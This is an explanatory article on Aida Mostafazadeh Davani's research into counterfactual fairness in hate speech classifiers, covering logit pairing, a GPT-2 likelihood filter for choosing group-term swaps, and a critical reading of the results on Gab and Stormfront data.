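# Aida Mostafazadeh Davani on Counterfactual Fairness in Hate Speech Detection

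## What is counterfactual token fairness, and why is it hard to apply to hate speech?

Hate speech detection automatically sorts text into hateful and harmless. Websites with more posts than people can read use it to decide what to remove or pass to a moderator. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from thousands of posts labelled by hand and then gives each new post a score. Counterfactual token fairness (CTF) is the standard that this score should stay the same when the word naming a social group is replaced with the name of another group. This standard clearly suits a sentence like "Some people are gay", but it may not suit hate speech that insults one particular group by using a stereotype about it.

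Aida Mostafazadeh Davani worked on this difficulty as a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, before defending a thesis in April 2022 and joining Google Research that August. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues set out the idea in a 2020 preprint, *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*. The same six authors reworked it in a 2021 workshop paper, *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*. Both papers build on earlier work about why classifiers flag harmless mentions of groups.

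### Unintended bias

Hate speech targets social groups, so words that name them, such as "Muslim", "women" or "immigrant" (social group terms), appear often in hateful posts. A classifier trained on those posts learns the association and scores harmless posts containing the same words too high. In the 2020 preprint's example, "Muslim" appears often in the hateful training posts, and the classifier wrongly flags more of the harmless posts that contain it.

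In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) had traced the mechanism in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic (roughly, rude enough to drive people out of a discussion) or not. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the held-out test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had about the same share, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a program that treated the word itself as evidence of toxicity would have been right more often than not. The networks could take context into account, but they had so few harmless uses of the word to learn from that training didn't force them to.

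Dixon and colleagues said a classifier has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some group terms than on comments containing others. They distinguished this from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the scores. If a classifier scores comments about being gay too high, a site that deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder to talk about being gay. A site that sends high-scoring comments to reviewers first would instead publish those comments sooner than others.

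The numbers in these studies come from old classifiers, but the problem persists. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small classifier on news-site comments and found error rates 16.5 percentage points higher on comments mentioning gay people than on comments mentioning no group. Large language models do better. When Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, put different groups into otherwise identical sentences, the differences in wrongful flagging between groups largely disappeared in four current models. However, changing the group still changed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates, depending on the model.

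### Scoring a sentence and its counterfactuals alike

Dixon and colleagues compared error rates over whole sets of comments. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, compared scores for individual sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ordinary toxicity classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, a gap that is clearly wrong even without calculating error rates.

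To state the requirement exactly, let $f(x)$ be the score for sentence $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of its counterfactuals, the copies of $x$ in which another social group term has replaced the original one. The classifier satisfies CTF if, for every sentence and every counterfactual $x'$ in $\Phi(x)$,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is some small tolerance. No real classifier meets this everywhere, so in practice researchers report a gap, the average difference between a sentence and its counterfactuals:

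$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

They then average the gap over all sentences that contain a group term. Smaller is fairer. For the pair above the gap is 0.96, nearly as bad as it can get. (Davani's 2021 paper takes the differences between raw scores instead of between probabilities, so its CTF figures can exceed 1 and do not compare directly with those of Garg and colleagues.)

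The raw score is called a logit, $g(x)$. A fixed S-shaped function turns it into the probability $f(x)$. Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP), the training method that Garg and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty on logit differences to whatever the classifier was already minimising:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |g(x) - g(x')|$$

$J$ is the ordinary loss, which measures how far a sentence's score is from its correct label $y$, and λ sets the weight of the pairing penalty. To save computation, they drew one random counterfactual per sentence at each step instead of using them all. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to a logit of about 3.9 and 0.02 to about −3.9, so the "gay"/"straight" pair would incur a penalty of 7.8 times λ, which training can reduce only by bringing the two scores closer together.

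At λ = 5 both sentences scored 0.14. Most of the change was in the score for "gay", but the score for "straight" rose. Garg and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. "Blindness" replaces every group term with one placeholder, and augmentation adds the swapped sentences to the training data under the original label. The table gives each method's toxicity score for "Some people are gay" and for the same sentence with three other group terms.

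| Training method | "gay" | "straight" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The gap in the blindness row is zero by construction, but with the cut-off at 0.5 the classifier would flag all four harmless sentences. A classifier can satisfy CTF by being consistently wrong, so a CTF gap means little without accuracy figures next to it.

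At λ = 5, CLP reduced the average gap on harmless comments from a second internet forum from 0.140 to 0.002, while the classifier's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones barely changed. For group terms left out of the pairing, the gap fell much less, from 0.091 to 0.076.

The main alternative to CTF is equality of odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates across groups. The classifier should catch the same share of the toxic comments that mention each group, and let through the same share of the harmless ones. A classifier can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose "gay" and "straight" never occur in the same kinds of sentence. A classifier that labels every sentence in the data correctly then meets equality of odds, even if its scores would change when "straight" replaced "gay". Another classifier might meet CTF by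 giving identical scores to every swapped pair, but fail equality of odds because it is right only about the sentences in which "gay" normally appears. In the experiments, CLP at λ = 5 halved the average difference between groups in true negative rates (0.084 to 0.041) but widened the difference in true positive rates (0.082 to 0.112).

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper that equality of odds suits tasks such as sentiment analysis, where group terms play no special part, but is poorly suited to hate speech detection, where the group term is key information. This criticism seems a little overstated, because a classifier that made no mistakes would satisfy equality of odds however much the group terms mattered, but could still fail CTF.

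### When the two sentences should not score alike

Garg and colleagues recognized that some counterfactual pairs should get different toxicity scores, and called them asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, a good classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently because only the first is a common insult on internet forums. Stereotypes produce many such pairs. The 2020 preprint by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues uses the example of a post that calls a Muslim a terrorist because of their religion. Replacing "Muslim" with "Jew" changes the meaning of the sentence because the stereotype no longer applies. Forcing equal scores on such a pair can hurt the stereotyped group, since the classifier may learn to let the original insult through.

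The change to the formulas is simple: remove the asymmetric cases from $\Phi(x)$ and apply the penalty to the rest. Identifying those cases is hard, and Garg and colleagues doubted that anyone could define a perfect rule, because the answer varies with the task and the readers' culture.

As a rule of thumb, Garg and colleagues created counterfactual pairs only from comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic. Most substitutions will leave a harmless comment harmless, except for the occasional one that targets a vulnerable group. If a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, most substitutions will remove the toxicity, so the two versions shouldn't receive equal scores. The rule has exceptions even in theory. Garg and colleagues give the example of a harmless comment about "black power", which may well become toxic when it mentions "white power" instead.

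Training posed a bigger problem. With ordinary training, the average gap on toxic comments was 0.241. Some of that was presumably the same unintended bias as before, and some was the classifier responding correctly to who was under attack. A method that spared asymmetric pairs should have kept much of the gap. Yet when Garg and colleagues applied CLP at λ = 1 to the non-toxic comments alone, the gap on toxic comments fell to 0.029. Applying it to all comments at the same λ reduced the gap to 0.010, so limiting CLP to non-toxic comments had made very little difference.

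The reason is that a neural network stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it adjusts as it learns. Garg and colleagues compared the embeddings of the group terms by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity between group terms was 0.25 after ordinary training. It rose to 0.81 after CLP on non-toxic comments only, at λ = 5, close to the 0.87 after CLP on all comments. The easiest way for the network to score non-toxic comments alike was to make the group terms nearly interchangeable. Because a word has the same embedding in every sentence, this also made the network score toxic comments more alike. The results for group terms left out of the pairing fit this explanation, since their gap on toxic comments hardly changed, from 0.071 to 0.068.

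To gauge the harm, Garg and colleagues examined the toxic comments on which the ordinary classifier and the λ = 5 classifier disagreed. Only the ordinary classifier was right on 83 of them, and one author judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. None of the 20 comments that only the λ = 5 classifier got right were judged to have one. The pattern is fairly clear, though the counts are small and rest on one person's judgment. The λ = 5 classifier must have misclassified about two thirds of the 83 comments for some other reason.

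### Why not delete the group words?

If training makes the group terms nearly interchangeable, one could simply remove them. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, including Davani, tested what is lost by doing so. Their main data was the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,655 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, which they had labelled for hate speech. They picked 25 words for groups and religions that weighed heavily in a simple classifier's decisions and deleted them from both the training and the test posts.

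They needed to measure two things. For wrongful flagging they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 words. They assumed that none of these was hate speech, quotations aside, so any article the classifier flagged counted as an error. For the ability to find real hate speech they used the F1 score on held-out Gab posts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags:

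$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It runs from 0 to 100 here and is low if either component is low. Accuracy would be misleading because only 372 of the 1,586 test posts were hateful, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 77% of the time.

With the words left in, BERT (a widely used language model of the time, which they trained further as a classifier) classified 77.8% of the New York Times articles correctly and called the rest, more than a fifth, hate speech. Deleting the words raised accuracy to 89.8% but cut F1 on the Gab posts from 67.9 to 63.4, mostly because recall dropped from 66.8 to 60.1. The classifier flagged fewer harmless articles but missed more hateful posts, as one would expect if naming the target is part of what makes a post hateful.

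These are averages over ten training runs that varied by about three points of F1, so the drop is not enormous. In their second dataset, taken from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, deletion lowered F1 only from 55.4 to 54.6, and the classifier already got 92.3% of the articles right before deletion. Another team repeated the Gab experiment and found the same pattern. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, got lower scores throughout, but deletion again raised accuracy on the articles (70.5% to 84.4%) and lowered F1 (60.1 to 57.8).

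Kennedy and colleagues proposed keeping the words and limiting how much each could affect the hate score by itself. They estimated a word's importance by masking it and measuring how far the score fell, averaged over many versions of the sentence in which a language model had filled in different neighbouring words. During training, they penalized the square of that importance for each of the 25 words. Because the estimate averages over different neighbours, the penalty applies to what a word contributes regardless of context, and the classifier can still learn that certain combinations of words are hateful. A mild penalty gave an F1 of 69.5 and 83.2% accuracy on the articles, both better than ordinary training. A penalty ten times as strong gave an F1 of 66.7 and 90.1% accuracy, which matches deletion on the articles and loses about a quarter as much F1 as deletion does.

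That was a better trade-off than deletion, but the penalty still applies to every listed word in every sentence, including sentences whose meaning depends on which group is named. Garg and colleagues ended their paper by asking for better ways to recognise asymmetric counterfactuals. Davani's two papers address this problem by using a language model to estimate how probable each swapped sentence is.

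## How does Davani's method decide which group swaps should leave the verdict unchanged?

Davani's method keeps a swap only if a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, gives the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. The idea is that an insult built on a stereotype reads naturally with the stereotyped group's name and oddly with most others, while a neutral sentence reads about equally well with many names.

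### Why some swaps should not count

In the 2020 preprint, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues draw on earlier work that distinguishes calls for violence, which are offensive whichever group they name, from prejudiced remarks, which depend on what people already believe about the group. The 2021 paper gives the example of a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries and insults those countries. The post is still hate speech if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but with "women" it no longer works as an attack, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues say that the label changes. They conclude that a fair classifier should ignore the group's name only in contexts where the groups are interchangeable.

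The method also assumes that a sentence's probability indicates whether the label has changed, which is much less certain. A post demanding the deportation of all Canadians is improbable but as hateful as the same demand about Mexicans. The method would discard that swap even though the verdict should stay the same.

### The closest possible world

The method's justification in the 2021 paper comes from the philosophy of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard analysis in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On this analysis, the statement "If Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered" is true if the window stays intact in the worlds where Suzy doesn't throw the rock and everything else is as close as possible to how it was. A world where she doesn't throw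 it but a storm breaks the window doesn't count, because it differs from ours more than necessary.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues treat the original sentence as the actual world and each swapped sentence as an alternative. Only alternatives close to the original need to receive the same score. But Stalnaker and Lewis never specified exactly what makes two worlds similar. Lewis relied on our everyday sense of overall similarity, which varies with the purpose of the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with New York and San Francisco, which are similar in cost of living but not in topography. Likewise, "Muslim" and "Jewish" are similar in that both name religious groups, but they evoke different stereotypes.

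Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argued that researchers use counterfactuals without checking whether they fit social categories. Testing their example, "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission," means imagining the same Nora with a different race and nearly everything else unchanged. Some philosophers hold that races don't exist, which would leave nothing to change. Others hold that history and power created racial categories, and if so, it is doubtful that one can change Nora's category separately from the rest. The test fits most easily with the view that race is a biological attribute, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

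Garg and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2018. They wrote that they changed only the identity words in a text, not anyone's identity, so the intervention was well defined. That seems right, since anyone can replace "Muslim" with "Jewish" in a sentence without a theory of what religion or race is.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also objected that similarity is vague and depends on who is judging it, and the reply doesn't help with this. They asked designers to state their criterion of similarity and explain why it is socially justified. The 2021 paper cites them and offers a criterion, the probability that a language model gives to the sentence. This is at least explicit, and researchers can check how well it works.

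### The likelihood filter

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues first compiled a list of 77 social group terms, taking terms from Dixon and colleagues and adding related words from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each sentence containing one of the terms, they generated copies that each replaced it with a different term from the list.

They then scored every version with the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 reads from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The log-likelihood of a sentence $x$ made up of the words $x_0, x_1, \dots$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

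$$\log P(x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Because probabilities are below 1, their logarithms are negative, and a log-likelihood closer to zero means a more probable sentence. The filter keeps the counterfactuals that are at least as probable as the original:

$$x_{cf} = \{x' \in \text{substitute}(x, S) : P(x') \ge P(x)\}$$

Here $S$ is the list of terms and $\text{substitute}(x, S)$ is the set of swapped copies. The filtered set $x_{cf}$ replaces $\Phi(x)$ in counterfactual logit pairing.

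This example uses the sentence "Some elderly drivers should not be on the road" and three substitutes for "elderly". The log-likelihoods in the table are invented for illustration.

| Term in the sentence | Log-likelihood (invented) | Swaps kept if this version is the original |
|---|---|---|
| older | −40.2 | none |
| teenage | −40.6 | older |
| elderly | −41.0 | older, teenage |
| Buddhist | −48.5 | older, teenage, elderly |

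If the original sentence contains "elderly", the filter keeps "older" and "teenage" as substitutes and discards "Buddhist", which makes the sentence about 1,800 times less probable (a difference of 7.5 in natural logarithms). Training then pushes the classifier to give elderly, older and teenage drivers similar scores. If the original contains "older", no substitute is as probable, so the sentence gets no counterfactuals and the pairing penalty doesn't apply to it. In general, barring ties, a sentence gets one counterfactual for each term that would be more probable than its own, so a sentence whose term ranks tenth gets nine.

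The table also shows that the rule doesn't measure closeness, since a swap that makes the sentence a thousand times more probable passes while one that makes it slightly less probable fails. The result also depends on which version was in the training data, which should have no bearing on whether two sentences deserve the same label. "Buddhist" and "older" are paired if the original post said "Buddhist" but not if it said "older", although the two sentences are the same in both cases.

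Suppose a harmless joke in the training data says that men belong in the kitchen. GPT-2 would probably give the version about women a higher probability, so the swap would pass. The penalty would then pull the classifier's hate-speech scores for the two versions together, which could partly lower the score for the sexist one. This follows from the published rule, but neither paper reports how often it happens.

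### Hateful and harmless posts

The likelihood filter applies the same test to every post regardless of its human label, unlike the rule of thumb that Garg and colleagues used.

| Rule | Harmless post | Hateful post |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | All swaps | No swaps |
| Likelihood filter | Swaps at least as probable as the original | Swaps at least as probable as the original |

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues criticize both halves of the older rule. Using every swap of a harmless post adds noise, because groups can't all appear in the same contexts and nobody would write many of the resulting sentences. Excluding swaps of hateful posts doesn't help the groups whose names are most strongly associated with hate speech. The likelihood filter pairs a hateful post about an unusual target with versions that name more stereotypical targets, and the classifier learns to score them similarly.

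The filter also tends to leave out harmless posts that mention a group in its usual context, which are among the posts that a biased classifier wrongly flags. For example, GPT-2 would very likely rank "Muslim" first in a post about a Muslim family celebrating Eid, so the post would get no counterfactuals. The rule of Garg and colleagues would have paired it with every counterfactual.

### Ranking two million posts from Gab

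Before training any classifier, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 could identify which group a post originally named. They drew 15 million posts at random from a public archive of Gab and kept the roughly 2 million English posts that mentioned exactly one term from the list. For each post, they generated 64 counterfactuals and ranked the original among them by log-likelihood. They took a high rank as a sign that the post was stereotypical, because the surrounding words fitted the named group better than the others.

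GPT-2 gave the original group term the highest probability in 2.9% of posts and ranked it in the top tenth in 13.9%. With 65 versions of each post, a random ordering would put the original first about 1.5% of the time and in the top tenth about 10% of the time, so GPT-2 did only slightly better than chance.

Even this small advantage may not come from context. If GPT-2 always ranked the most common terms first, regardless of the rest of the post, the original term would still come first more often than in a random ordering, because common terms appear in more posts.

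This worry is more serious because the average rank in the preprint varied widely from term to term, with a standard deviation of 15.33. If context made no difference and each of the 65 terms had its own fixed rank, the standard deviation would be about 18.8. The observed figure is over four fifths of that. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues read the variation as a sign that Gab users write about some groups in more stereotyped ways than others, which is plausible. But a language model that gave some words higher probability regardless of context would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require checking where each term ranks in posts that originally named a different group.

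Another result better supports the idea that context matters. When the original term ranked second, the term above it came from the same social category, such as race or gender, in 86.03% of posts. When the original ranked in the top tenth, 72.46% of the terms above it came from the same category. Grammar may explain some of this, though, because the list mixes nouns with adjectives and singulars with plurals, so "men" fits wherever "women" does and "blind" often doesn't.

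A high rank also doesn't mean that a post is hostile to the group it names. The 2021 paper prints four posts in which every swap lowered the probability. One claims that women lie about rape, which is a stereotype about the named group. But another says land was stolen from whites, and a third alleges a conspiracy to deny Jews their land. Both attack someone other than the group they name. GPT-2 detects that a group's name is predictable from the other words, which can happen for reasons other than stereotypes.

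### Checking the rankings with people

The 2021 paper adds two tests with human annotators. In the first, three annotators saw 500 posts in which the original term had ranked first. The term was removed, and they had to pick it from four options. On average they chose correctly for 74.88% of the posts, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that people, too, can often tell which group such a post is about. It doesn't show that the group is easier to identify in these posts than in others, because the annotators didn't do the same exercise with posts in which the original term had ranked low. The other three options were also random, which probably made some of them easy to rule out.

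The other test is closer to what the filter has to do. For 250 items, annotators saw a sentence with two possible substitutions and chose the one that better preserved both the hate speech and the likelihood of the sentence. Their choices matched the model's 63.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 250 items, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but annotators still disagreed with the model on more than a third of the choices.

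Vague instructions don't seem to be the whole explanation. The annotators agreed with one another fairly well about which swap was better, and they often chose a different one from the swap GPT-2 ranked higher. Their agreement on Fleiss's measure, which corrects for chance, was 70.81 out of 100 in this test, up from 58.43 in the fill-in-the-blank test.

The annotators all co-wrote the paper. They had experience in labelling hate speech and had not seen these sentences before. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues preferred them to untrained annotators because earlier studies had found experts more accurate, and because annotators' own stereotypes can affect their judgments. These are reasonable grounds for using experts, but they don't justify choosing people who designed the method and know what it is supposed to find. The question they answered also mentioned likelihood, which the model was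 measuring too, so agreement should have been easier to reach.

### Common words, rare words and the term list

The likelihood of a whole sentence mixes two things that the filter would need to keep apart. Write $a$ for the words before the group term $t$ and $b$ for the words after it. Then

$$\log P(x) = \log P(a) + \log P(t \mid a) + \log P(b \mid a, t)$$

A swap leaves the first part unchanged. The middle part is the probability GPT-2 assigns to the group term after the opening words, and it is higher for common words in almost any context. The last part measures how well the rest of the sentence suits the group, which is what matters for a stereotype. If "white" is 50 times as probable as "Sikh" after the opening words, the rest of a sentence about Sikhs must be more than 50 times as probable after "Sikh" as after "white" for the original to score higher.

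Posts that name rare terms will tend to get more counterfactuals than posts that name common ones, regardless of what the posts say about the groups. This is an inference from the published formula, and neither paper tested it.

GPT-2 also splits rarer words into several pieces, called tokens, and each extra token adds another negative number to the sum. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took the idea of comparing likelihoods from Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, a collection of sentences for measuring stereotypes in language models. To avoid penalizing words of several tokens, Nadeem and colleagues had averaged over the tokens instead of adding them up:

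$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The formula in Davani's two papers has no such average. However, the appendix of the 2021 paper mentions "perplexity scores", which are normally calculated from the average, so the program may have differed from the formula. Averaging would not fully solve the problem, because the second word in "middle eastern" is easy to predict from the first and can raise the sentence's average without making the sentence more natural.

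The list of terms includes "ashen", "deafen" and "paralyze", which don't name groups and presumably came from WordNet as relatives of "white", "deaf" and "paralyzed". The appendix prints 76 entries instead of 77, and "protestant" and "african" each appear twice, which leaves 74 different terms.

The stray words probably do little harm as substitutes. A sentence about "deafen" people is improbable, so the filter should discard it, whereas a method that uses every swap would keep it. The stray words cause more trouble when they appear in the original post. If the program matched words without checking their meaning, it would count a post about a strike that could "paralyze" a city as mentioning a social group. It could make the same mistake with "old", "straight" and "white", which are group terms but have many other uses. GPT-2 would almost certainly rank "white" first in a post about the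 White House, and this would count towards the 2.9% even though no stereotype is involved.

### Using a biased model on purpose

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use the stereotypes in a language model, which researchers usually treat as a defect to remove, to detect stereotypes in other text. GPT-2 learned from text that people wrote, so if that text often links a group with a stereotype, the model should assign the stereotype a higher probability when the sentence names that group. In their broader impact statement, they say they want hate speech classifiers to learn these associations in order to protect the groups that stereotypical rhetoric targets.

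The approach therefore needs a model that is biased enough. Nadeem and colleagues tested language models for such bias with pairs of sentences about a group, one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical, for example that girls tend to be more "soft" or more "determined" than boys. The smallest GPT-2 had a modest bias, favouring the stereotype in 56.4% of all test items and 60.4% of the single-sentence items, where 50% would mean no preference. Larger versions favoured it more often, up to 60.1% overall, so they might have suited the filter better. These results are only indirect evidence about the filter, because Nadeem and colleagues varied the description of a group, while the filter varies the group being described.

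Their results for Muslims are an exception, which is awkward because both of Davani's papers use Muslims and terrorism to explain the method. (According to the 2020 preprint, a sentence about terrorism should become more probable with "Muslim" in it. According to the 2021 paper, the model should predict a decrease. This is presumably a slip, since it would make the filter do the opposite of its intended purpose.) The word "terrorist" appears in 20% of StereoSet's stereotypes about Muslims. Yet when Nadeem and colleagues combined BERT with two larger versions of GPT-2, the combined model chose the stereotype about Muslims only 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than the alternative, and they could not explain why.

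The filter's reliance on bias that GPT-2 has learned also affects which groups benefit. GPT-2's training text came from web pages linked on Reddit, so it should be better at recognising stereotypes common there. If an insult relies on a stereotype about a small or rarely discussed group, GPT-2 may assign it no higher probability with that group's name than with any other. The filter would then accept the swaps, and the classifier would learn to score the insult like its harmless variants.

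## Did the method make classifiers fairer?

In both of Davani's papers, classifiers trained with the likelihood filter gave swapped sentences much more similar scores. The filtered classifier detected hate speech less well than an ordinary one in the 2020 preprint, but as well or better in the 2021 paper. However, the scores also moved closer together on sentences built around stereotypes, where the method was supposed to let them differ. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent with one another.

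### The two experiments

For the preprint, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained BiLSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and keeps a running memory of what it has read. In 2021 they used BERT, which learns general patterns of English before it is trained to detect hate speech. The training posts came from the Gab Hate Corpus and the Stormfront dataset. In the 2021 versions, 2,254 of the 27,557 Gab posts (8%) and 1,196 of the 10,944 Stormfront posts (11%) were labeled as hate. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing.

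They compared the filter with other ways of choosing counterfactuals for logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the scores of a sentence and its counterfactuals. One method, from Garg and colleagues, paired only harmless posts. Another swapped group terms only within a social category, for example one racial group for another. In 2021 they added two more methods, one replacing the group term with random words and the other with the ten terms closest to it in GloVe, a set of word embeddings. Both papers also include an ordinary classifier without pairing and a masked one, which hides the group terms.

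Neither paper includes an obvious control, a classifier trained on every swap of every post, so readers can't tell how much the filter adds to plain pairing.

In 2021, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave the pairing penalty the same weight, λ = 0.2, in all five methods. They chose this value after plotting results for several settings, in which a larger λ gave smaller gaps but a lower F1. The same λ may still have penalized some classifiers more heavily than others. Their formula sums the score differences over all of a post's counterfactuals, but their text describes an average. If their code used the sum, a post with 76 counterfactuals would count far more than a post with three, which would handicap any method that uses many swaps.

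Davani's team measured CTF on two sets of test sentences. The template set, from Dixon and colleagues, contains artificial sentences such as "You are a" followed by an adjective and a group. Only the adjective should affect the classification, so the gap between groups should be small. For the stereotype set, the team took sentences from Nadeem and colleagues' StereoSet that American crowdworkers had written as stereotypes, and replaced the group with every term on their own list. In 2021 this produced 25,565 sentences. If each original received all 77 terms, there were only about 330 originals.

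### Results in 2020

When the ordinary BiLSTM was trained on Stormfront, changing the group named in a sentence moved its predicted score by an average of 0.43 on the template set and 0.50 on the stereotype set. Filtered pairing reduced both gaps to 0.04. F1 on the Stormfront test posts fell from 53.38 to 49.60, mostly because precision dropped from 45.7 to 41.5. A larger share of the posts the classifier flagged were therefore harmless, even though the method is meant to reduce wrongful flagging.

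The filter did better than the other ways of choosing counterfactuals. Pairing only harmless posts gave an F1 of 46.76 and swapping within categories gave 46.83, and neither narrowed the gaps as much. Masking compared better with the filter, leaving gaps of 0.08 on the template set and 0.05 on the stereotype set, with a slightly higher F1 of 50.63. So the filter looks like a good way to choose counterfactuals, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer pairing to hiding the group terms.

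### Results in 2021

The BERT results look much better for the filter. The gaps in this table are differences between logits, so they aren't comparable with the 2020 gaps.

| Training method | Gab: F1 | Gab: template gap | Gab: stereotype gap | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: template gap | Stormfront: stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 73.30 | 1.99 | 2.22 | 78.52 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
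| Masking | 71.24 | 1.99 | 1.78 | 70.91 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Pairing, same category | 62.10 | 2.24 | 0.97 | 80.31 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Pairing, random words | 66.45 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 80.62 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Pairing, GloVe neighbours | 68.50 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 79.28 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Pairing, harmless posts only | 70.02 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 77.62 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Pairing, likelihood filter | 73.31 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 81.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

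The filter has the highest F1 and the smallest gaps on both datasets. On Gab it left F1 unchanged, while the other pairing methods lost between 3 and 11 points. This is probably the best evidence that the choice of counterfactuals matters.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues credit the filter's higher F1 on Stormfront to its removal of noisy artificial sentences. That explanation is doubtful, because pairing with random words must produce very noisy sentences, yet it also raised F1 by 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the filter.

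A smaller gap between logits also doesn't always mean that a classifier treats groups more equally. Suppose a sentence has a logit of 2 and its counterfactual has a logit of 1. If training halves every logit, they become 1 and 0.5. The gap has halved, but both logits are still above the usual cut-off of zero, so no classification changes and F1 stays the same. Logit pairing encourages this kind of shrinking, although the ordinary loss counteracts it. Davani and her colleagues didn't publish how often swapping the group changes the classification, which would show how much of the improvement is real.

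### Differences in error rates between groups

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also checked equality of odds by measuring how much error rates varied between groups. The figures below are standard deviations across group terms, so lower is fairer. "Best other method" means the lowest figure among masking and the four rival pairing methods.

| Rate compared across groups | Dataset | Plain BERT | Likelihood filter | Best other method |
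|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | Gab | 38.3 | 37.5 | 38.3 |
| True positives | Stormfront | 40.8 | 42.8 | 40.7 |
| True negatives | Gab | 23.0 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| True negatives | Stormfront | 25.3 | 23.1 | 25.4 |
| False positives, New York Times | Gab | 6.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False positives, New York Times | Stormfront | 11.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The filter improved on plain BERT in five of the six rows, but some other method did better than the filter in four. On Stormfront, the filter made true positive rates slightly less equal.

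The true positive figures are weak evidence either way. The Stormfront test set has only about 240 hateful posts, or roughly three for each term on the list. A standard deviation of percentages can't go much above 50, and it gets close to 40 only if many groups have rates near 0 or 100, which happens when each rate depends on a handful of posts. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin, Barbieri, Davani and colleagues had already warned that group comparisons within these datasets are less reliable than those on the larger template and New York Times sets.

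Davani's team enlarged the test set with swapped copies of the posts, which presumably inherited the originals' labels. Calculating a true positive rate requires a correct label for every post, but the method assumes that a swap can change the label, so some of the copies may be mislabeled.

The New York Times figures are more reliable because they use 500 articles for each group term. The variation in wrongful flagging fell by almost two thirds for the classifier trained on Gab and by more than four fifths for the one trained on Stormfront. This is good evidence that filtered training made wrongful flagging more even. It doesn't show that wrongful flagging became rarer, since the rates could be even but still high.

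### Should the stereotype gap shrink?

In the preprint, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues assumed that every swap in the stereotype set was asymmetric, meaning that the two versions could deserve different verdicts. They therefore expected a fair classifier to show a larger gap there than on the template set, but both gaps were 0.04. They acknowledged this in their discussion and explained it partly by noting that stereotypes aren't always hateful.

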